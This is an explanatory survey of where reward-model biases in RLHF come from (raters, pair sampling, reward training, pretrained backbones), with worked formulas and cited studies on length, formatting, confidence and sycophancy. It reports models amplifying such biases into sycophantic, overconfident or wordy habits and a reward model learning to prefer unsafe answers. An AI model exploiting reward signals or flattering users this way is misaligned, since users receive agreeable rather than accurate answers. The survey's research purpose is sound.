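# Whether Reward Model Biases Come from Human Raters or from Reward Learning

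## How a reward model is trained and where a bias can enter

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that estimates how good people would find the answer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the methods that turn a language model trained only to continue text into an assistant such as ChatGPT. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer, so developers collect many such choices and train the reward model to predict them. The trained model can then score far more answers than people could read.

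Reward models often score long, confident, heavily formatted or agreeable answers higher than their quality warrants. These properties are surface features, meaning that they can vary without changing an answer's substance. Researchers disagree about where the higher scores come from. They may accurately reflect what people like or the shortcuts people take when judging, or the learning process may have produced them. The source matters to developers because hiring more careful judges will not fix a fault in the learning process.

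### Collecting the choices

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the language model against the reward model's scores. To collect preferences, a developer samples two answers to a prompt, usually from a recent version of the model in training, and shows both to a rater, a person who compares or scores model answers. Some raters work for data vendors under detailed written instructions, while others are users of a chat product who see two answers side by side and click on one. On some early projects, raters marked their choice on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but the developers kept only which answer was preferred. Each comparison produces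 a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one the rater chose.

The label only compares the two answers, so if both are wrong, the rater picks the one that is less wrong. The label does not record the rater's reason. One rater may choose the longer answer because it covers a case that the shorter one misses, and another because it looks thorough, but their labels will be identical. Much of the dispute about where biases originate is an attempt to infer these unrecorded reasons.

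Human labels are also expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller vendor contract costs about $500,000, with batches arriving weekly over about six weeks. Many teams therefore use AI-labelled data, in which a language model chose the preferred answer, although the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset.

### Fitting the score

A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, called the backbone. The developer attaches a small layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the answer into one number, the score, then fine-tunes the network so that chosen answers score above rejected ones.

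The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from the statistics of paired comparisons. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Only differences count, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. For each preference pair, training reduces the loss

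$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

which is close to zero when the chosen answer already scores far above the rejected one and grows large when the order is wrong. Developers usually make a single pass through the data, since further passes tend to make the network memorise particular pairs.

A real figure shows what this does to a surface feature. WebGPT is a dataset of about 19,600 human comparisons between long answers to open questions. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that the longer answer was the chosen one in 55.7% of its pairs. The distance from 50% is the label skew for length. Now imagine a reward model that can see nothing except which answer is longer, and that gives the longer one a fixed bonus *d*. Its average loss is

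$$-0.557 \log \sigma(d) - 0.443 \log \sigma(-d),$$

and this is smallest where σ(*d*) equals 0.557, which gives

$$d = \ln\frac{0.557}{0.443} \approx 0.23.$$

That is a modest bonus; a feature that won nine comparisons out of ten would get a weight of 2.2. A real reward model reads the whole text, so the right weight for length may differ from 0.23. If the longer answers in WebGPT also tend to be more accurate, for example, part of the 0.23 is due to accuracy. But the calculation illustrates what is meant by a weight that the labels support. A reward model shows amplification when it gives a surface feature more weight than that.

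### What the biases look like

Researchers test whether a surface feature affects a score by building counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer rewritten to differ mainly in that feature. In the table, the examples about exercise come from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), and the confidence example comes from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026).

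| Surface feature | Plain version | Version with more of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One ten-word sentence: exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress | The same three benefits in 41 words, with jogging, cycling and cortisol levels added |
| Confidence | "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" | "The answer is…", followed by the same answer |
| Formatting | A sentence naming better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood | The same three benefits as a numbered list |
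| Sycophancy | A statement that research shows exercise has several health benefits | "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", followed by praise for the question |

Reward models still have these biases. Fein and colleagues tested five, including the one that led a standard public ranking at the time. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated without hedging. All five were also sycophantic. On questions that a model otherwise got right, adding a user's wrong suggestion made it score the wrong answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. The length bias varied between models. An older model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, marked them down. Trying to remove a length bias can therefore create the opposite one.

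### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

The scores exist to be used. Policy optimisation means training a language model, or selecting among its answers, to obtain high reward model scores. The simplest form is best-of-*N*: sample *N* answers and keep the one with the highest score. The form used in RLHF proper adjusts the language model itself, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and adds a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the ideal result of that training as

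$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, *r* is the score, and β is the strength of the optimisation; a weaker penalty means a larger β.

In this formula, assume the starting model is equally likely to give a short answer or a long one, and the two differ only in the WebGPT bonus, which scores the long one 0.23 higher. At β = 1, the optimised model gives the long answer 55.7% of the time, the same rate at which raters chose it. At β = 10, the share is about 91%. The usual penalty in the experiments of Singhal and colleagues corresponds to β = 25, where the share would pass 99% if training reached the ideal result. Best-of-*N*, given one short and one long candidate, returns the long one every time. A slight preference among raters can thus become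 a fixed habit of the assistant without any misreading of the labels. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments on WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230 after PPO.

Optimisation of this kind shifts probability towards the answers that the reward favours, among those the starting model can already give, so Shapira and colleagues conclude that it can amplify a bias but not create one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a real case. One reward signal, designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem that did not. It did so in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers outside the personality, partly because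 model-written text went back into later training data. The case is evidence about the optimisation step, not about raters.

### Five places where a bias can enter

If optimisation only enlarges what the reward already contains, the origin must lie earlier. There are five places to look.

- Raters' settled tastes. Some raters would choose the longer, warmer or more confident answer even with ample time and full knowledge. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may favour a reply that feels supportive of the user without sharing the user's belief. The label then reports a real preference, whether or not a developer wants to serve it.
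- Raters' shortcuts. A rater who is short of time or expertise may take length as a sign of care, or a firm tone as a sign of knowledge. Given a reference answer and another half hour, the same person might choose differently.
- The sampling of answer pairs. Raters choose only between the answers in front of them. If the fuller answers also happen to be the more accurate ones, the labels cannot show which property the raters rewarded, a problem known as confounding. A skew can even arise with no rater at all. The makers of a dataset called RLCD prompted a language model for a good answer and a poor one and labelled the pair accordingly, and Singhal and colleagues found the longer answer on the chosen side 63.1% of the time.
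- The training of the reward model. A limited number of labels has to teach the network to weigh everything that matters in an answer. Length is easy to detect and accuracy is hard, so the fitted score may lean on length more than the labels support.
- The backbone. The pretrained model brings its own associations. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) listed, among the presumptions behind the method, that a reward model holds no preferences except those in the data collected for it. One pair of reward models tells against this. They came from the same developer and the same preference data, but asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom".

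With AI-labelled data the first two entries change character, since the tastes and shortcuts are then those of the labelling model.

### The competing accounts

Shapira and colleagues call sycophancy "a feature of the preference distribution" rather than a failure of reward modelling. *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a correction to preference training, also places the bias in the labels, to which each rater adds a constant offset. Singhal and colleagues call reward models the "dominant source" of the growth in response length. Bharadwaj and colleagues hold that standard training turns slight artifacts in the data into much stronger preferences, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes RLHF as greatly amplifying a small length skew already in the labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trace biases to the pretrained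 model on which a reward model is built, writing that reward models "are not a blank slate". Lambert's textbook traces sycophancy, wordiness and formatting habits to the people who supply the data, but considers wordiness and formatting habits easier to detect and correct in training.

These claims can all be true, because they concern different features and compare different things. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and a reward function that can take any value. Under those assumptions, any bias in the reward must come from the labels, so their result shows that a bias among raters is enough to produce a sycophantic reward model, but not how much a real training run adds. Singhal and colleagues single out the reward model mainly in contrast to PPO, which earlier work had tended to blame. They also describe reward models as easily influenced by length biases in the preference data,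 so their finding does not rule out raters as a source. Christian and colleagues measured values, such as the relative weight given to love and freedom, and a backbone could determine those while having little effect on length or confidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the gap between people and reward models was wide for jargon and vagueness but narrow for lists.

So a single reward model might get its sycophancy from raters, its preference for jargon from training, and its preference for the word "freedom" from its backbone. The reward for a single feature can also have several sources. If a reward model adds 0.60 for length but the labels support only 0.23, the extra 0.37 must come from training or the backbone. The 0.23 may itself combine the effects of raters who like long answers, raters who took length as a sign of diligence, and pairs in which the longer answer was better.

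## What raw human labels show about length, style and confidence

In most human preference datasets, the longer answer wins somewhat more than half the time. Formatting and a confident tone also predict which answer people pick. These patterns exist before anyone trains a reward model, so they are the baseline for judging whether reward learning amplifies them.

### How often the longer answer wins

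In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined about 700,000 preference pairs and found that the chosen answer was the longer one in around 60% of them. People did not supply all the labels, so this figure does not describe human preferences alone, though it is often read that way. The pairs come from eight merged datasets, and the largest, UltraFeedback, with about 340,000 pairs, is AI-labelled, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes.

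The length skew also differs among the eight sources. Chosen answers were longer on average in UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and SHP (a set of Reddit comments). In HH-RLHF, an early and widely used set of human comparisons between chatbot answers, the very shortest answers lost more often than they won. However, Liu and colleagues do not list it among the sources with longer chosen answers on average.

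For labels that came only from people, the best-known figures come from a less direct method. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to recover the rules behind a set of labels. A language model reads a pair of answers with its label and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. The method groups near-identical rules and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining rule to the pairs, picking the first answer, the second, or neither if the rule is irrelevant. The researchers count how often the pick matches the rater's.

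*Reward Bias Substitution* reports that a rule that picks the longer answer matched 57.1% of the human labels from Chatbot Arena and 57.7% of those from PRISM. The rule applied to more than 96% of the pairs in each dataset. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote. PRISM consists of conversations about contested topics with people from many backgrounds. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), its participants wrote their own prompts and scored the answers from 1 to 100.

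Some of the same researchers later measured many surface features at once. For Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read each pair and marked which answer was wordier, which was more confident, and so on. They compared those marks with the raters' choices using a measure they call strength, which in their set-up amounts to

$$\text{strength} = (2p - 1) \times \frac{n_{\text{valid}}}{n_{\text{total}}}.$$

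The fraction is the share of pairs in which Gemini picked a side, and *p* is how often, in those pairs, the rater chose the answer with more of the feature. A strength of zero means the feature does not predict the rater's choice. In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from the summer of 2024, wordiness had a strength of 0.16. The wordier answer therefore won 58% of comparisons if Gemini picked a side every time, or a slightly higher share of the remaining pairs if it sometimes abstained.

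They found a much larger skew in MultiPref, in which two experts, two non-experts and the language model GPT-4 Turbo all labelled the same 10,000 pairs.

The table converts each strength into a share, assuming Gemini always picked a side. The last column gives the length-only bonus, calculated as it was earlier for WebGPT.

| Dataset | Who chose | How the longer answer was identified | Longer answer won | Length-only bonus |
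|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | Count | 55.7% | 0.23 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | AI applying a length rule | 57.1% | 0.29 |
| Chatbot Arena, summer 2024 | Visitors to the site | AI picking the wordier answer | about 58% | 0.32 |
| PRISM | People who wrote the prompts | AI applying a length rule | 57.7% | 0.31 |
| MultiPref | Experts | AI picking the wordier answer | 65–66% | 0.62–0.66 |
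| MultiPref | Non-experts | AI picking the wordier answer | about 68% | 0.78 |
| MultiPref | GPT-4 Turbo | AI picking the wordier answer | about 69% | 0.80 |
| *RRM* training data | People and AI models | Count | about 60% | 0.41 |

The two Chatbot Arena figures come from different methods but differ by only about a point, which makes both more believable. In MultiPref, experts and non-experts saw the same answers, so the gap of roughly three points between them must come from the raters rather than from how the pairs were sampled. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb. But most of the skew is common to both groups, and comparing them cannot explain that part. It is also unclear from the labels why MultiPref is so much more skewed than Chatbot Arena, since both the raters and the answers differ.

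Not every dataset favors longer answers. In the human rankings collected for *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), which allowed ties, preferred and rejected answers showed no discernible difference in average length or in the number of different words. Where raters do favor length, the preference has limits. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), people scored answers one at a time, and the scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. A reward model that learned a fixed bonus per word would therefore keep rewarding length past the point where those raters stopped.

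### Separating formatting from length

In the 2024 Chatbot Arena data, structured formatting was the strongest feature, at 0.17, and wordiness was second. Factual correctness, as Gemini judged it, was at 0.11, and confident statements and extra examples were at 0.10 each. These features overlap. An answer with headings and three bulleted lists is usually also long, so a voter who likes either property will seem to like both. To separate the two, a researcher has to look at formatting while holding length fixed.

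Chatbot Arena's operators did something similar for their leaderboard. The site ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with one score θ per model. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for the style of the two answers:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \cdot (s_A - s_B)\big).$$

Here *s* lists style measurements such as length and the amount of formatting, and γ holds the weight of each. When all the parameters are fitted together, γ accounts for the votes that style predicts, so a model no longer climbs the ranking just by writing long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that length was a dominant style factor and that the correction reordered the models substantially. The operators introduced a similar control for sentiment in 2025.

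The regression used for style control cannot separate votes for length from votes for the extra information that came with it, which matters for tracing the bias to its origin. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) argues that length affects preferences mainly through such information, though the judge in that study was GPT-4. If the same is true of human raters, style control removes some deserved credit along with the undeserved.

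### Finding features nobody thought to test

All the results so far depend on someone guessing which features to measure. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the features from the data, using the same procedure on seven datasets.

The researchers first turn each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a text's content, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. The result encodes how the two answers differ, but people cannot read it. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then rewrites each difference as a combination of 32 features, only about four of which are active for any one pair. To find out what a feature represents, the researchers give a language model five pairs in which it is strongly active and have the model write a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second model marks new pairs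 using only that description, and the researchers discard the feature if the marks do not match its activity.

Only then do the labels come in. For each feature *z*, a regression estimates

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell),$$

where ℓ is the difference in word count between the two answers, α is a constant, and β and γ are fitted weights. Including ℓ means that β captures what the feature predicts over and above length. Movva and colleagues report the outcome as a change in win rate. On Chatbot Arena, an answer with headings, lists and bold text had a win rate 19 percentage points higher than an answer of equal length without them. So the taste for formatting there is more than a taste for length in disguise.

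Two features predicted choices in every dataset. Raters favored direct, on-topic answers, and they favored structured formatting over plain paragraphs. In Community Alignment, where participants choose the best of four answers to mostly their own prompts, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points. That dataset records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate weight for each rater. They found that about 18% of raters preferred paragraphs, and that raters differed more on this feature than on any other. A reward model that gives each answer the same score for everyone learns the majority's preference and applies it to that 18% as well.

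Most other preferences belonged to particular datasets, and several changed sign between them.

| Feature | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A flippant joke in place of advice | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF |
| An informal tone | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| A critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
| Refusing an unsafe request | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena |

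The Reddit data are the SHP set, which *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes as users' collective preferences between pairs of comments written by people in 18 of the site's forums. Unsurprisingly, this audience enjoys jokes more than paid raters do. Audience only partly explains the differences between datasets, because the labels also depend on which answers people compare. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, the labels can't show a preference about formality. PRISM and Community Alignment both told participants to hold conversations guided by their values, yet the features that emerged were quite different. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, and the answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment had one model write four answers expressing diverse values, and those differed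 mainly in content.

One result from Community Alignment shows that a raw correlation can mislead. Answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, but the raters seem to have been rejecting irrelevance. When Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on those labels could still learn to mark down sustainability itself, including in answers to people who had asked about it.

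### Do people penalise doubt?

Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that the raters behind preference datasets were biased against expressions of uncertainty. *Reward Bias Substitution* attributes reward models' penalty on hedged answers to this bias, and Movva and colleagues credit the same work with showing that training on HH-RLHF makes models more overconfident.

Later measurements mostly agree that raters prefer confident answers. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 points lower at equal length, and this feature was present in 23% of pairs. On Reddit, definitive, unqualified answers gained 8 points. People wrote those comments, so the habits of language models cannot explain the result. On Chatbot Arena, Findeis and colleagues found that confidence predicted votes about as well as factual correctness did.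 They measured a strength of 0.10 for confident statements, which corresponds to a win rate of about 55%, and −0.05 for answers that acknowledged their own limits.

Findeis and colleagues found that PRISM participants, like Chatbot Arena voters, tended to choose the more confident answer. But Movva and colleagues found that the same participants marked answers down by 8 points for asserting definitive opinions. The two results are compatible if people want firm statements of fact but dislike being told what to think about abortion or religion. PRISM participants also marked answers down by 14 points for declining to express any view on a controversial topic. In Community Alignment, making a recommendation depend on the user's circumstances changed the win rate by only 1 point. People do not seem to penalize every kind of qualification, so "confidence bias" may be too broad a name for the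 preferences in these labels.

A more serious problem with the HH-RLHF figure is that the feature covers answers that express uncertainty *or deflect* instead of replying directly. A rater who asks for a recipe and gets "I'm not sure, what do you like to eat?" has good reason to prefer the other answer, because this one gives no recipe. The 14 points therefore combine any dislike of hedging with a dislike of not getting an answer, and the labels alone are not enough to separate the two. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model may learn from such pairs to avoid all uncertainty, when the raters only wanted help where help was possible.

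The analysis also reasonably left out questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might dominate those choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The 14-point and 8-point figures therefore describe advice and conversation, where often nobody can say whether the confident answer was wrong. Developers worry most that raters will prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one, and testing for that requires answers whose accuracy someone has checked.

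Human labels also show signs of sycophancy. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features of human choices.

### What a reward model can learn from a correlation

A reward model can learn a feature that predicts people's choices even if the feature doesn't cause them. Liu and colleagues point out that if 80% of winning answers were longer, a model could reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. On Chatbot Arena's labels, the same method would reach about 57%. This signal is weak, but it is available in nearly every pair and takes almost no compute.

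Movva and colleagues showed that such a signal does reach the model, using Chatbot Arena voters' dislike of refusals. They trained a reward model on the votes and tested it on the safety questions of a standard benchmark. It scored 8.9%, compared with 25% for guessing, because it had learned to prefer the unsafe answer. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained again, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the other parts of the benchmark. The labels therefore explain much of the problem for refusals. Drawing the same conclusion about length or confidence would require a comparable experiment.

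Raters' reasons for their choices are harder to recover. Some participants in Community Alignment wrote down their reasons, and in 60.4% of cases the reason matched at least one of the features that Movva and colleagues' method had found active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. This is decent evidence that the features mean something to raters, but weaker evidence that they caused the choices, since, as the researchers acknowledge, people are poor at describing their own reasoning.

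More labels of the same kind would not settle the matter either, for a reason that Liu and colleagues set out formally. Suppose that raters care only about quality *S*, so that a choice depends on β*S*, where *S* is now the difference in quality between the two answers. Suppose also that in the sampled pairs the difference in length, *A*, always rises exactly in step with quality, so that *A* = *bS*. Then

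$$\beta S = (\beta - b)S + A,$$

and a reward model that gives length a weight of 1 fits every label exactly as well as one that gives it no weight at all. Real answers are never so perfectly confounded, and pairs in which the shorter answer is better pull the two explanations apart. But the fewer such pairs there are, the less the labels constrain the weight on length.

The skews in the table provide baselines, such as the bonus of about 0.3 for Chatbot Arena's votes. But testing whether a trained reward model exceeds a baseline requires comparing the model's scores with people's choices on the same answers.

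## Whether longer answers win because they are better

The preferred answers in most preference datasets tend to be longer. This could be because raters like length itself, because longer answers are often better, or both.

### How a skew can appear without a taste for length

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. One arrow runs from an answer's quality to the label, because raters tend to choose better answers. Another runs from quality to length, because a model with more relevant information usually writes more. With only these two arrows, longer answers win more than half the time, even though length doesn't affect anyone's choice. If raters also preferred length itself, that would add a third arrow, from length to the label, but longer answers can win more often with or without it.

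Length can also affect quality, because extra words can carry extra information. Quality is then a mediator, a step through which length helps an answer win. An analysis that removes the whole effect of length also removes this benefit, and Chatbot Arena's style control has the same weakness.

Raters can be another source of confounding. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers chat products in which the person who types the prompt also chooses between the answers, so what that person wants affects both the prompt and the choice. People who want thorough answers may ask different questions from people who want quick ones. A reward model could then learn to favor thorough answers to the first group's questions, even when someone else asking them would want a quick answer.

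A reward model can favour longer answers more often than raters do, even if the raters judge only quality. Suppose raters always choose the better answer, which is longer in 60 of 100 pairs. The reward model can judge quality in only 50 of these pairs, and it picks the longer answer in the other 50. If the better answer is also longer in 60% of the pairs the model can judge, the model picks the longer answer in 30 of them. It therefore picks the longer answer in 80 of the 100 pairs, compared with 60 for the raters.

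Using length also makes this model more accurate. It gets 50 pairs right by judging quality and 30 of the other 50 right by length, for an accuracy of 80%. Tossing a coin for the second group would give 75%. The model's scores can also be correct. In the pairs it cannot judge, the longer answer has a 60% chance of being better, and a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 represents that chance. The 80% figure appears only when someone turns the scores into yes-or-no choices, which makes a 60% chance count as a certain win (the thresholding effect).

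Separating the pairs by length reveals the shortcut. The model in the example is right in every pair where the longer answer is better, but in only half of the pairs where the shorter answer is better. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) split test data from HH-RLHF this way. The chosen answer was longer in 58% of pairs. They attribute length bias largely to raters who "disproportionately favor longer outputs". The 58% figure cannot establish that, because the imaginary raters above produce a larger skew with no such preference.

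### Statistical control for length

OpenAI researchers met this problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), one of the first large projects to train a language model on human preferences. Raters compared a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts with those written by the posts' authors, and preferred the model's 70% of the time. But they also tended to prefer longer summaries, and the model had learned to write summaries of the maximum permitted length.

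OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* estimated the effect of length with a logistic regression that predicted each choice between two summaries from which model wrote the summary and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero, which represents equal lengths, lowered the win rate of the model trained with human feedback from 70% to 65%, so length accounted for 5 of the 20 points above chance. Length also accounted for about a third of the gap between this model and one of the same size trained only on human-written summaries. OpenAI concluded that length explained a minority of the gains.

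That conclusion is reasonable, but the 5 points may not be a bias. OpenAI noted that people who write summaries trade conciseness against coverage. A longer summary of a Reddit post may win because it mentions a detail the poster's question depends on, and the regression attributes that win to length.

Marking school essays raises the same difficulty. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) asked whether length is a legitimate part of writing competence or a source of error in marking. They found that length affected highly trained raters' scores beyond what the writers' language proficiency explained. But equally proficient students can differ in how much they have to say, so controlling for proficiency doesn't fully settle the question either.

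A later version of the method became a standard correction for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, modelled the chance that model *m* beats baseline *b* on instruction *x* as

$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right).$$

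The θ terms describe the two models' general strength, the middle term describes the effect of length, and the last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. Here $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers and *s* is the standard deviation of their difference. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in the length gap matters less. Setting the middle term to zero gives a length-controlled win rate.

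The correction made the benchmark harder to game. Before it, one GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9% when told to be concise to 64.3% when told to be detailed; afterward, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's ranking of models also came closer to Chatbot Arena's, with the rank correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the AI judge rewarded length more than Arena's human voters did, though those voters may like length too.

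Dubois and colleagues also found a case where the correction fails badly. They cut most of a model's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. With most answers now useless, the raw win rate was 3.7%. Length control raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the truncated answers' losses to their length. Penalizing large length weights reduced the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

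Regression also needs the lengths of the model's answers to overlap with those of the baseline's. As *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out, if a model always writes more than the baseline, nobody can tell how good its answers would be at the baseline's length. The regression still produces an estimate, but it is an extrapolation to answers the model never wrote.

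Even with good overlap, the analysis cannot adjust for causes that nobody measured. Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. It planned randomised trials to avoid this problem.

Training a reward model to ignore length carries the same risk. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, Bu and colleagues (2025) examined two such methods, one that balanced length in the training data and one that learned separate scores for length and quality. Both weakened the link between length and score, but they also predicted preferences less accurately overall and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer. On those prompts, the extra detail may well have made the longer answer better.

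### Matching answers on length

Instead of correcting for length afterwards, a researcher can compare answers that are about equally long. Hu and colleagues did this after proposing an account of why length matters in the first place. They split an answer's quality into two parts, which they assume simply add together:

$$Q \propto D + H.$$

*D*, or desirability, covers properties such as correctness and consistency that do not depend on length. *H*, or information mass, is the amount of information in the answer, estimated with conditional entropy, a measure of how much the answer adds beyond the question.

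To test the split, Hu and colleagues first varied desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the original answers to versions that had the same text pasted three times in a row. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost. They then varied the amount of information. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones, but the benefit had a limit. Answers averaging 708 words beat the standard GPT-4 answers 71% of the time, while those averaging 913 words beat them 67% of the time.

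These results rule out a judge that simply counts words, but not one with a milder preference for length. A judge could penalize obvious repetition and still prefer the longer of two sensible answers with the same content. Copying a whole answer three times is also so conspicuous that the result may reveal little about ordinary wordiness.

The human part of the study is more useful for tracing label skew. Hu and colleagues recruited 25 researchers and technology professionals to compare GPT-4's concise and detailed answers with its standard ones. Hu and colleagues then replaced the standard answers with GPT-4 answers of similar length to the concise or detailed ones, matched in 200-word bands up to 1,000 words. The detailed answers won 61.6% of comparisons with the standard answers and 56.0% with the length-matched ones. The concise answers' win rate rose from 10.8% to 29.6%. In both cases,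 matching length moved the win rate slightly less than halfway to 50%.

Concise answers still lost heavily after length matching, so brevity alone does not explain their poor results. Part of the remaining gap may reflect imperfect matching, since a 60-word answer and a 190-word answer fall in the same band. Matching also changes the reference answer used for comparison. A 500-word reference answer differs from a 350-word one in more than length, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an answer to a given length may alter its quality.

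They also used these human votes to criticise regression. For concise answers, the length-controlled win rate was 35.2%, while GPT-4's uncorrected win rate was 16.0%, much closer to the human figure of 10.8%. This test is not quite fair, because length control estimates what would happen if the answers were equally long, and that should differ from the votes of people who dislike short answers. A better objection is that a concise answer as long as a detailed one would no longer be concise.

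### Making the weaker answer longer

The most direct evidence comes from *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which practising lawyers compared answers to 30 realistic legal tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels (excellent, good and intermediate), following instructions that set how precise, complete and nuanced each level should be, along with three other qualities. In 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers chose the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

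The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of those comparisons, so no regression could have reliably separated the effect of length from that of quality. Comparing pairs by the size of their length gap also helped little, because the lawyers chose the higher-level answer about as often in the pairs with the smallest gaps (64.0%) as in those with the largest (65.7%).

Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent answer by about as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new target was 2,000. Twelve of the original lawyers returned and made 300 judgments on pairs they had already seen in their original form. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so they now chose the supposedly weaker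 answer more often than not.

To divide the original advantage into parts, the researchers used a simple model:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

*L* is the part of the advantage associated with length, and *Q* is the rest. Solving the equations gives an *L* of 13.3 percentage points and a *Q* of 7.0, so about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage was associated with length. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

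This calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that reversing the lengths changes nothing else. The second assumption is hard to believe. A model with 1,000 more words for a legal analysis will probably use some of them to raise further points. If that extra substance is worth *k* percentage points, the second equation should be $p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L - k$, and the simple model overstates *L* by *k*/2. If *k* were 10 points, the true *L* would be 8.3 points, or 41% of the original advantage. If the rewriting instead made the weaker answer worse, *k* would be negative and the 66% estimate would be too low.

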